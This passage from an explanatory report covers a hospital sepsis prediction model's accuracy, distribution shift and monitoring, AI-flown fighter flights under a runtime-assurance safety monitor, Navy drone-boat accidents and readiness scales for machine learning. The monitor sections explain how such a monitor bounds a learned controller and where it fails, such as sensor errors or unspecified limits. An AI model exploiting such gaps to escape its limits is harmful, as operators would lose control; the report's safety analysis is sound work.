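The main result was an area under the curve of 0.63. This measure, like the discrimination score for AI agents, is based on ranking: it shows how often the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's own documents had given figures between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

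At Michigan's threshold, the model flagged 18% of patients and caught 33% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. For every 1,000 hospital stays, this works out roughly as follows:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Staff therefore got about seven false alarms for each correct one. The practical benefit was smaller still, because all but about five of the 22 patients received antibiotics in time and may not have needed the alarm. If the alarm could help only those five, staff would have to check 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

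Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, but that billing codes alone are too imprecise to be clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

The timing of the alerts may matter more. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so when a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the score rose and the model appeared to predict what the doctor already believed. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of this on 77,000 hospital patients. When the researchers used only scores from before any tests or treatment for sepsis, the model did no better than chance. In Houston, the median warning time was zero minutes, and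 half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after sepsis had begun.

Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also said that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, whereas doctors and nurses on a ward would want a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed more cases, and the model already missed two thirds of them at Michigan's threshold. The threshold also can't explain the figure of 0.63, because that figure summarizes performance across all thresholds.

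### When Covid-19 patients arrived

Soon after the first Covid-19 patients arrived at Michigan's hospital, nurses reported that the sepsis alarm was going off too often. The hospital paused it in April 2020, three to four weeks after the first of these admissions. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts at Michigan and in three other health systems. They compared the period three weeks before each system's first case with the period three weeks after it:

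| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer healthier patients. This explains only part of the rise in the share. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be a share of 14%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were new or sicker.

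Covid-19 also fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, according to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. A fever that might once have suggested a bacterial infection was now often due to a virus.

An example with partly invented numbers shows how this affects an alarm. Before the pandemic, 1,000 Michigan patients produced 181 alerts, of which 22 were correct. Suppose Covid-19 patients replace 200 of these patients, none of the replacements has bacterial sepsis, and 60% of them trigger the alarm. They add 120 false alerts. The other 800 patients still produce about 145 alerts, of which 18 are correct. The total rises to about 265 alerts, and the share that are correct falls from 12% to 7%.

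Epic had built the model from the records of patients treated between 2013 and 2015. Its formula stayed the same when a new disease changed the patient population, which made this a clear case of distribution shift.

Wong and colleagues counted alerts without checking whether they were correct, so it is unknown how much less accurate the alarm became. Some alerts may have correctly identified patients who were getting worse, since more than a quarter of people in hospital with Covid-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed their response to the alarm for bacterial sepsis, so even an accurate alert could prompt the wrong treatment. Michigan's decision to pause the alarm was reasonable given the nurses' evidence, particularly as it had found few untreated patients even in normal times.

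### The revised model

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It replaced the single formula with an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits to four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

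| Health system | Area under the curve | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis | False alarms per 1,000 visits (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 160 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 110 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 60 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 40 |

The new version was better than the old one at every site and on every measure. On the same visits, the old version had areas under the curve between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis, the new version still had areas between 0.80 and 0.90, which suggests that Epic has largely fixed the timing problem.

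The model's performance still varies widely between hospitals. Wong and colleagues think it is better at finding sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay. Michigan and Oregon, where the model did worst, contributed data only from large referral hospitals with many such stays. The first version also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

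The table also somewhat overstates the model's performance. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had not had one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

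Another study suggests that the usual way of scoring such models is too generous. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,951 stays in three hospitals near Boston. Judged by each patient's highest score in the relevant period, the model had an area under the curve of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for each true one. When the researchers instead checked each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the area fell to 0.62 and the model gave 24 false alerts for each true one.

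The hourly figure is closer to what clinicians experience, because they must decide whether to act on an alert when it appears, without knowing whether a higher score will follow. But it may be unusually low. Wong and colleagues also judged individual scores, over a 12-hour period, and found areas between 0.75 and 0.85. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the model itself, because the Boston hospitals had not tuned it and Tuttle and colleagues averaged their results differently.

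### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients and records its predictions but does not show them to clinicians. Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area, did this with the second version before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 198,494 visits between March and August 2024.

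The model's area under the curve was 0.89 on the definition of sepsis it had learned to predict. At a threshold of 9, it caught 82% of cases, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours. It would also have flagged about a fifth of all patients, and only 11% of those flagged had sepsis. The hospitals learned this without sending staff any false alarms.

A silent trial also gives a cleaner measurement of the alarm's accuracy than a live one, because clinicians don't see the alerts. Researchers usually count a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician has ordered cultures and antibiotics, and a visible alert can prompt those orders and so appear correct.

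The main cost is time. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 visits a month and 3% of the patients have sepsis, and the model catches about 60% of them. With n cases, the 95% margin of error on that percentage is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/n)

Reducing the margin of error to ten percentage points takes about 92 cases, or three months of data, and reducing it to five points takes about 370 cases, or a year. If the model is good, patients go without its help while the hospital collects the data. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently because their hospitals already depended on the alarm, so they switched to the new version and ran the old one in the background.

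A silent trial cannot show what clinicians would do with the alerts. Dutta and colleagues point out that good statistics do not guarantee better care. They found only one study linking Epic's model to better outcomes, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alarm than before. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, so if the alarm made staff record more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even without better treatment.

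### Validation and thresholds at each hospital

The four health systems needed thresholds between 14 and 37 to catch the same share of cases. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's 14. Because the score is not a probability, a hospital cannot work out the right threshold from the score alone.

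Local validation means checking the model against the hospital's own patients and choosing a threshold from the results. The choice depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a needless check. If 12% of flagged patients have sepsis, staff make about seven needless checks for each useful warning, so the alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of that warning outweighs the burden of those checks. A rapid response team may accept that ratio even if a busy ward does not. The best threshold can also differ within a hospital. For patients admitted through Mass General Brigham's emergency departments, a threshold of 18 gave the best balance, twice the overall figure.

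This work requires data specialists and an agreed definition of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the model's area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions, so two competent teams could reach different conclusions about the same model. Training the model locally takes even more data. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 visits from five months, which a small hospital might need years to collect.

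It is not yet clear whether local training is worth this effort. Every site in Wong and colleagues' study had done it, so they could not compare tuned and untuned versions. In Tuttle and colleagues' patient-level analysis, the untuned version scored 0.86, which is within the range of the tuned versions, although the patients were different.

### Monitoring for drift

A model that passes its first validation can become less accurate as patients, treatments or record systems change, which is called drift. Drift is usually slower than it was in April 2020. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives an example for 100 intensive care patients, 11 of them with sepsis. A model trained on data from 2008 to 2010 missed one more case in 2017–2019 than in its original period and raised seven more false alarms. A model can also cause drift itself. If its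 warnings lead to treatment that prevents harm, later records will show patients with the same warning signs doing well. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation in which such effects made both the model in use and other models perform worse.

Hospitals can monitor the data that go into the model, the alerts that come out, and how often the alerts are right. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues list possible causes of trouble, such as new laboratory tests, a software update, a merger with a rural clinic or a new disease. They recommend a committee that monitors accuracy and an easy way for doctors and nurses to report odd behaviour. Depending on the cause, the committee may recalibrate the model, retrain it or switch it off.

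The checklist sets no thresholds for action, so hospitals have to choose their own. The alert rate is the quickest measure. A rule requiring a review whenever the share of patients with alerts rose by half, from 9% to 13.5%, would have triggered across the 24 hospitals in the third week after the first Covid-19 case, when the share reached 15%. Michigan paused its alarm in the fourth week. But that threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and a lower one would cause needless reviews.

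A higher alert rate also does not show whether the alerts are wrong. Accuracy is a better measure, but it takes longer because the hospital has to wait to learn which patients had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues calculated accuracy for each week of their trial and found no drift, but a few months is too short to rule out gradual ageing. In an emergency, the nurses' complaints may be the best evidence available, provided someone has the authority to act on them, as the hospital's AI committee did at Michigan.

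### Changes approved in advance

Retraining a model to correct drift may require new authorization if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device and the change is significant. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to avoid this with a predetermined change control plan. In its application, the manufacturer specifies which changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

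A plan for a sepsis model could allow retraining on each hospital's records if the new version catches a minimum share of cases without exceeding a set number of false alarms. It would not let the manufacturer turn the model into a test for another disease. Such plans work best for foreseeable drift. Nobody writing one in 2019 would have listed Covid-19, though a general provision for recalibrating the model when the patients change might have helped. Monitoring is still necessary, because someone has to notice that the model needs changing.

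### Alert fatigue

People who receive many unhelpful alarms tend to pay less attention to later ones, including those that matter, which hospitals call alert fatigue. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became less likely to accept computer reminders as they received more of them, especially repeated ones. Ostermayer and colleagues add that alerts about conditions a doctor already knows about are a familiar cause of this fatigue. Many of the first version's sepsis alerts were of this kind.

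The evidence on how false alerts from the sepsis model affected clinicians' responses is mostly indirect. The validation studies count false alerts, but none measures whether clinicians responded more slowly or less often after receiving many. The nurses' complaints at Michigan show that they found the alarm a burden, but do not show that they had begun to ignore it. The laboratory experiments on trust after errors suggest that they might have, but the participants in those experiments were not responsible for patients.

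Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this because an eight-hour mute greatly reduced alerts in their simulation, although it did not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same mute and found that the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. False alerts are most common soon after admission, and an early one can mute a correct alert a few hours later. A hospital could let a sharply higher score override the mute, but neither group tested this.

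Another option is to have someone check the alert before it interrupts a doctor. In a children's emergency department, a nurse receives the alert and clinicians then meet briefly to discuss the patient, according to *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025). This can filter out false alarms, but it takes several people's time.

Clinicians can also rely on an alarm too much. Finlayson and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists became worse at detecting disease when software marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Clinicians with a sepsis alarm could make a similar mistake by assuming that a patient who triggers no alert does not have sepsis. Michigan's first version gave no alert in two thirds of sepsis cases.

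Hospitals have been slow to change their reliance on Epic's sepsis model. About 170 of Epic's customers were using it when the Michigan study appeared. By August 2025, 95 organizations had adopted the second version, but more than 100 were still using the first.

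## An AI-flown fighter aircraft with a safety monitor

Mass General Brigham could test its sepsis model silently because the predictions affected nobody until staff saw them. A silent trial would show much less about an AI system that flies an aircraft, because each manoeuvre changes the situation the system has to handle next. Since 2022 the US military has therefore tested such systems in a real fighter, with human pilots on board who can take over. Researchers have used the same aircraft to test a software monitor that keeps the flight within set limits.

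### From simulation to flight

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019. It chose the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, as its test problem. In August 2020, eight teams entered AI systems in a contest of simulated dogfights. The winning system then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, according to *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a set of slides by the Air Force colonel who directed operational testing of the F-35.

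These systems are learned controllers, not language models. They turn data about the aircraft and its opponent into flight commands. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* describes how developers trained them by reinforcement learning in "billions" of simulations, which rewarded good moves and corrected bad ones. The controllers consistently beat human pilots in simulations, but these had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. Developers added one before the first real dogfights.

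The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. AI systems flew it 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (2023). DARPA shared these flights with one of the laboratory's programmes. Four developers supplied DARPA's controllers, which flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations in *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DARPA had skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft to save at least a year, so the controllers went straight from simulation to a full-size fighter.

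According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers retrained the AI daily, updating the flight software overnight and flying the new version the next morning. By September 2023 they had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights (DefenseScoop, 2024). They could load a new controller from a laptop beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off.

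In September 2023 the X-62A flew its first dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. It started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks, including nose-to-nose encounters. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. Hefron declined to say who won because the results are classified.

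The safety pilots switched between controllers during the flights and evaluated how each one flew. They could also disable the AI, but Hefron said they never had to take control from it. This is encouraging, but by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, 21 flights without a takeover are still compatible with a true takeover rate of up to 13% per flight. That figure also assumes that every flight tested the same system, whereas the engineers kept changing the software.

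Javorsek had raised this problem before the flights began. Carmakers could build trust over hundreds of millions of miles in thousands of vehicles, with a person ready to intervene, while the Air Force was trying to reach full autonomy with one aircraft and very few flight hours. He proposed turning whole squadrons of ordinary crewed aircraft into test aircraft and counting the hours flown between interventions.

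In May 2024 the X-62A carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 mph while pursuing a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight was a public display of trust but added little evidence about reliability.

### Real sensors in 2026

The early flights left out much of what makes air combat difficult. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The paper also describes the aircraft as too slow and expensive a testbed for the Air Force's plan to buy more than 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that would fly alongside crewed fighters. DARPA's follow-on programme, AIR, is meant to study several AI-flown aircraft at once, each with incomplete information.

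In April 2026 the AI flying the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that earlier tests had typically used simulated sensor data, which are much cleaner. Moving to live data is a distribution shift, so the result is a useful test of robustness. But Lockheed Martin, which built the AI, does not say how many intercepts the AI attempted, so the success rate is unknown.

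A parallel series of tests used a controller from an outside developer. The tests also tried out safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits its users have set, according to *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an Air Force Test Pilot School announcement on EIN Presswire. The announcement does not report how often the rules intervened or whether they ever failed. The school plans to add a radar next.

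### How runtime assurance works

Javorsek's slides include a flowchart for deciding whether a system is suitable for flight testing. Testers may fly a system whose output they cannot predict, as long as they can bound the output "with physical certainty". If they cannot bound it, they have to redesign the system or the test. Runtime assurance is one way to bound the output.

The learned controller proposes a command, such as a steeper dive. Nobody has proved that its commands are safe, so a monitor uses a model of the aircraft to predict, many times a second, what would happen if a simpler, verified controller took over and began a standard recovery. The learned controller keeps flying as long as that recovery would stay within the limits. Just before a safe recovery becomes impossible, a switch transfers control to the verified controller. The learned controller can resume control once the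 danger has passed.

The monitor therefore only has to check that the aircraft can still recover safely, without interpreting the learned controller or predicting its next move. F-16s already have a system of this type for human pilots, and it has saved a number of lives. If it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Suppose an aircraft is diving towards an altitude floor of 18,700 feet. Its speed V is 800 feet per second (about 545 mph) and its dive angle γ is 30 degrees, so it descends at

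V × sin γ = 800 × 0.5 = 400 feet per second

The recovery begins with a delay d of one second while the aircraft rolls level. The pull-up then takes a time T of five seconds, at about 3.5 g. During the pull-up the descent rate falls from 400 to zero, so it averages about 200. The height lost is

400 × (d + T/2) = 400 × 3.5 = 1,400 feet

The lowest height for switching is therefore 18,700 + 1,400 = 20,100 feet. If the aircraft is now at 22,500 feet, it will reach that height in 2,400/400 = 6 seconds.

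| Seconds from now | Altitude (feet) | Lowest point if recovery starts now (feet) | Spare height (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22,500 | 21,100 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 21,300 | 19,900 | 1,200 |
| 5.5 | 20,300 | 18,900 | 200 |
| 6 | 20,100 | 18,700 | 0 |
| 7 | 19,700 | 18,300 | −400 |

At seven seconds the aircraft is still 1,000 feet above the floor, but it can no longer avoid crossing it. A monitor that checked only the current altitude would not detect this. A real system would switch a little early, because the averaging slightly understates the height lost and the aircraft drops 40 feet every tenth of a second. With a margin of 200 feet, it would switch at 5.5 seconds. The monitor has to repeat the calculation continually, because a 45-degree dive at the same speed would need roughly twice the height to recover.

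### Sharing control instead of switching

A sudden switch can be disruptive, particularly with a person at the controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor for the X-62A that takes control gradually. It calculates s, the smallest distance from the limit at any point in the predicted recovery, which in the example is the spare height. It then sets a weight

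λ = e^(−βs)

where the constant β determines how close to the limit the monitor begins to act. When s is large, λ is close to 0, and it rises to 1 as s falls to 0. The aircraft receives the command

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × recovery command

If the pilot commands 0.5 g to push the nose down, the recovery commands 3 g, and λ is 0.5, the aircraft gets 1.75 g. The pilot still has some influence, but the aircraft begins to pull up.

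Singletary and colleagues tested this monitor in September 2024, in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot took the place of the AI and tried to cross the limits. In the first altitude test, the aircraft stayed between the floor of 18,700 feet and the ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the pilot always kept partial control. In other tests, the monitor also kept the aircraft out of forbidden airspace, even when this meant rolling the opposite way from the pilot's command.

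These flights are good evidence for the monitor, because they show it can restrain a determined human and the method does not depend on who gives the commands. There is less evidence for its use with a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a related monitor to keep a neural network trained by reinforcement learning from flying into another aircraft, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

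### What the monitor does not guarantee

If an aircraft starts in a state from which it can recover, the monitor is mathematically guaranteed to keep it in such states, whatever the pilot or AI commands. The guarantee applies only to the model, in which Singletary and colleagues treated the X-62A as a single point and ignored wind. They capped the command to limit the load on the pilot to 4 g, but the measured load sometimes exceeded this by a fraction of a g because the real controls respond in more complicated ways than the model assumes. A small safety margin would have covered the excess.

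The monitor also enforces only the limits that someone has specified. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the researchers suggest adding limits on its pitch and the angle at which its wings meet the air. A slower aircraft cannot pull up as hard, so losing speed could also make the predicted recovery wrong. The dogfight simulations had a similar gap, because they never damaged the aircraft's structure and so nothing in them led the controllers to protect it.

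Sensor errors can make the monitor fail even when its calculation is correct. If the altimeter in the example reads 300 feet too high, the monitor will switch 300 feet too low. The 200-foot margin covers most of the error, but the aircraft still goes about 100 feet below the floor. Independent sensors would help, as long as the same fault does not affect all of them.

This monitor also cannot judge tactics. An AI that pursues the wrong aircraft or turns into an opponent's line of fire may stay within all the limits. The recovery manoeuvre can also be wrong for the situation, as it was when Cruise's robotaxi dragged the injured woman while pulling over. Singletary and colleagues used a level 180-degree turn as the recovery, which suits an altitude floor or a boundary ahead, but they say that avoiding other aircraft would require a different manoeuvre.

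A monitor can also intervene when it does not need to. In the example, raising the margin from 200 to 1,000 feet would make the monitor take over after 3.5 seconds, even though a pilot who was about to pull up anyway still had another 2.5 seconds. To that pilot, the intervention would be what Woods and Sarter described as an automation surprise. Singletary and colleagues' monitor began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, and while the pilot pushed against the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control passed back and forth. A stronger intervention would have reduced the bobbing, but the researchers preferred to leave the pilot more control.

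### Measuring pilots' trust

Mark Kelly, a former head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, warned that fighter pilots would resist AI-flown aircraft unless they completely trusted them. Pilots may also trust them too readily. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned of both too little and too much trust, but found that few US military research programmes studied trust directly. Most tried to "build trust into the system" through features such as explanations and reliability.

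DARPA's programme was an exception. Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted two-seat L-29 training jets with sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses. In an approach Javorsek describes, the pilot does a mission commander's work during a partly automated dogfight while a helmet-mounted device tracks the pilot's eyes. A pilot who keeps looking up to check the flying probably does not trust the system much.

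Strictly, this measures reliance rather than trust, but unlike a questionnaire it can track changes during the fight. A pilot may also stop checking because other work has become too demanding, which could look like trust on an eye tracker.

Measuring a pilot's trust helps to calibrate it only if the AI's performance is measured too. Slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association, propose comparing the pilot's trust during the fight with an independent assessment of the AI based on its record in similar situations. They cite a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which people calibrated their trust better when they could see a system's current confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability. The Princeton results suggest a difficulty with this approach, because an AI system's confidence may be a poor predictor of when it is about to fail.

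*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports an experiment, partly funded by DARPA, in which pilots carried out other combat tasks during live manoeuvres while an autonomous system appeared to be flying. When a new system directed their attention, the pilots performed those tasks better, had a lower mental workload and trusted the autonomy more. Better performance with less effort is clearly useful. The increase in trust is harder to judge, because the AI was not really flying and because more trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before. A well-calibrated pilot should also lose trust when the AI flies badly.

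### The Navy's drone boats

The US Navy's tests of autonomous boats went much less smoothly. In August 2025 the Reuters journalist David Jeans reported on a test off California the month before. One drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the two boats. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water, and he declined medical attention.

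One person with direct knowledge, whom Jeans does not name, blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error. These included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment, so the exact causes remain uncertain.

The X-62A had people on board who could disable the AI at once, whereas the staff at the July test were still working on the first boat when the second one hit it. A monitor on each boat might have helped if it could control the engine without relying on the outside software, but it would also have needed the right limits. For example, a rule keeping the engine off during towing would probably have prevented the first accident, if someone had thought to include it. Stopping is also an imperfect recovery for a boat in a group, because it can become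 an obstacle, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The innovation unit did not explain why, and L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy unit that buys the boats also came under review after a series of setbacks, and the Pentagon could restructure or close it. In April the Navy unit had praised a demonstration of the control software for BlackSea's boats as a major step forward. Its leader had been dismissed before the collision, after an inspector upheld a complaint against him.

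The Navy continued with its plans after the accidents. In August the unit began accepting proposals for medium and large autonomous vessels that could carry containers and launch strikes. A software fault on one of these vessels could do far more damage than a collision between two speedboats.

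## Readiness levels and the European robustness requirement

The US Department of Defense has long rated the maturity of new technology on a scale from 1 to 9. The scale can be applied to a drone boat or an AI-flown fighter, although its designers had mainly hardware in mind. Researchers have since adapted it to machine learning. The European Union has instead made robustness a legal requirement for certain AI systems. Both approaches are meant to define in general terms when an AI system is fit for use.

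### Technology readiness levels

NASA uses the scale, known as technology readiness levels, to manage spacecraft projects. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles of a technology. At level 7, a prototype has worked in its operational environment, and at level 9 the finished system has operated successfully there. A system has the level of its least mature part, so a satellite with an antenna at level 5 is at level 5 even if everything else is at 9. This rule prevents a weak part from being hidden in a good average, but it doesn't account for faults that arise only between parts, such as those reported on the Navy's drone boats.

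Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a single readiness level is a poor measure for AI. Mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, so a successful field demonstration is good evidence of how they will perform in later use. But a learned system can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale also doesn't measure the quality of that data or whether operators understand the system.

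A learned system can also become less fit for use without changing. Epic's sepsis model would presumably have qualified for level 9 by early 2020 and would have kept that level when Covid-19 patients began to set off its alarm.

### The machine learning version

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*, adapted the scale for AI. They considered NASA's process excessive for most software but thought industry's usual practice was too loose, since teams often take an existing model, adjust it to their own data and put it straight into use. Their version has ten levels, each ending in a review.

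| Level | Main work | What reviewers check |
|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Develop an idea and its mathematics | Validity and novelty |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Run small experiments on sample data | Scientific rigour |
| 2. Proof of principle | Test in simulations and write formal requirements | Reproducible support for earlier claims |
| 3. System development | Turn research code into a prototype | Software practice and documentation |
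| 4. Proof of concept | Try real data from a possible use | Usefulness, data quality, privacy and security |
| 5. Capability | Hand over from researchers to a product team | Completed research tests and draft product requirements |
| 6. Application | Write product-quality code and test it on changed data | Code quality and legal compliance |
| 7. Integration | Connect to existing systems and test critical scenarios | Data pipelines and test suites |
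| 8. Mission-ready | Test the final form, including by silent trial | Every requirement, then whether to deploy |
| 9. Deployment | Monitor performance and incoming data | At regular intervals, whether to go back a level |

One of the tests at level 7 is metamorphic testing, which checks how outputs relate to each other instead of comparing each one with a correct answer. For example, a program that sorts photographs of rubbish should put a bottle in the same category when the picture is slightly darker. Testers can check this without knowing the right category, which helps when nobody has labelled the photographs.

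Reviewers either approve the system for the next level or list the tasks that remain. The head of the research team reviews level 0 alone, engineers join at level 3, and by level 8 the review panel represents everyone with a stake in the product.

Teams also calculate a risk for each requirement:

risk = probability of failure × value

where the value is a whole number from 1 to 10. A 1% chance of failure on a requirement with a value of 10 gives 0.1, as does a 10% chance on a requirement with a value of 1. Because the scale stops at 10, the loss of a production database can count for only ten times as much as the most trivial failure. The Princeton safety score has the same weakness.

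A record called a TRL Card accompanies the system through the levels. It names the owners and reviewers, identifies the versions of the code, model and data, and lists assumptions, biases in the data and known difficult cases. Developers often keep this knowledge within their own team. For Epic's first sepsis model, a card would have recorded that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes and used antibiotic orders as an input.

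Lavin and colleagues expect systems to move backwards as well as forwards through the levels. A team at level 6 might discover that its image-recognition software works only with a better camera than the product will have, and return to level 3. Reviewers can also send a component back, often because priorities or funding have changed. Some returns are planned, such as from level 4 to level 2 for more research and from level 9 to level 4. Any change to a deployed component sends it back to level 7 or earlier. A component that goes back must pass the later reviews again, which distinguishes a return from ordinary reworking.

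### An inspection system at each level

One of the paper's examples is an image-inspection system that began as pure mathematics. At levels 0 and 1, researchers found that a type of curved geometry arranged unlabelled data into a natural hierarchy. At level 2, they tried it on synthetic images, and it looked promising for anomaly detection (picking out images that differ from the rest).

Between levels 3 and 5, the team settled on two uses: finding defects in metal surfaces and helping experts find cancer in brain tissue. Reviews at this stage led to a requirement to show users how uncertain each result was. Reviewers were also concerned that users might submit mainly the images they found difficult, which would make the data unrepresentative of ordinary work.

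The project split at level 6. The metal inspector continued to deployment, while the medical version went through more research before a pharmaceutical company integrated it into its own software. After deploying the metal inspector, the team learned that data varied enough between sites to upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects. The team used the planned return from level 9 to level 4 and added this problem to its automated tests.

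The metal-inspection system had passed every review before the problem appeared, so the reviews did not prevent it. Monitoring after deployment and an agreed process for returning to an earlier level helped more. Hospitals needed different sepsis thresholds for much the same reason. A team could look for this kind of fault earlier by testing at several sites before level 8.

### Whether the levels prevent failures

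Lavin and colleagues describe their method as "proven" and support it with five projects, including this one. The projects show that teams in different fields can use the levels, but they are much weaker evidence that the levels prevent failures. The paper often asserts that a team would have overlooked a problem without the method, but it does not compare teams that used it with teams that did not. It also states that the researchers generated and analysed no datasets.

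In one of the projects, a NASA programme used AI to identify meteors in camera footage. The camera network grew sixfold and the programme discovered ten new meteor showers. These are real achievements, but automation alone could explain much of the improvement.

A convincing test would randomly assign similar projects to use the readiness levels or not, then count the serious faults that reached users. Few companies would agree to this. Simply comparing teams that use the levels with teams that don't would probably make the method look better than it is, because careful teams are more likely to adopt it. A company could still record each fault that reached its users and work out which review should have caught it. It could then drop reviews that never catch anything, since Lavin and colleagues accept that simple projects may need only some of the levels.

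### A proposal for military AI

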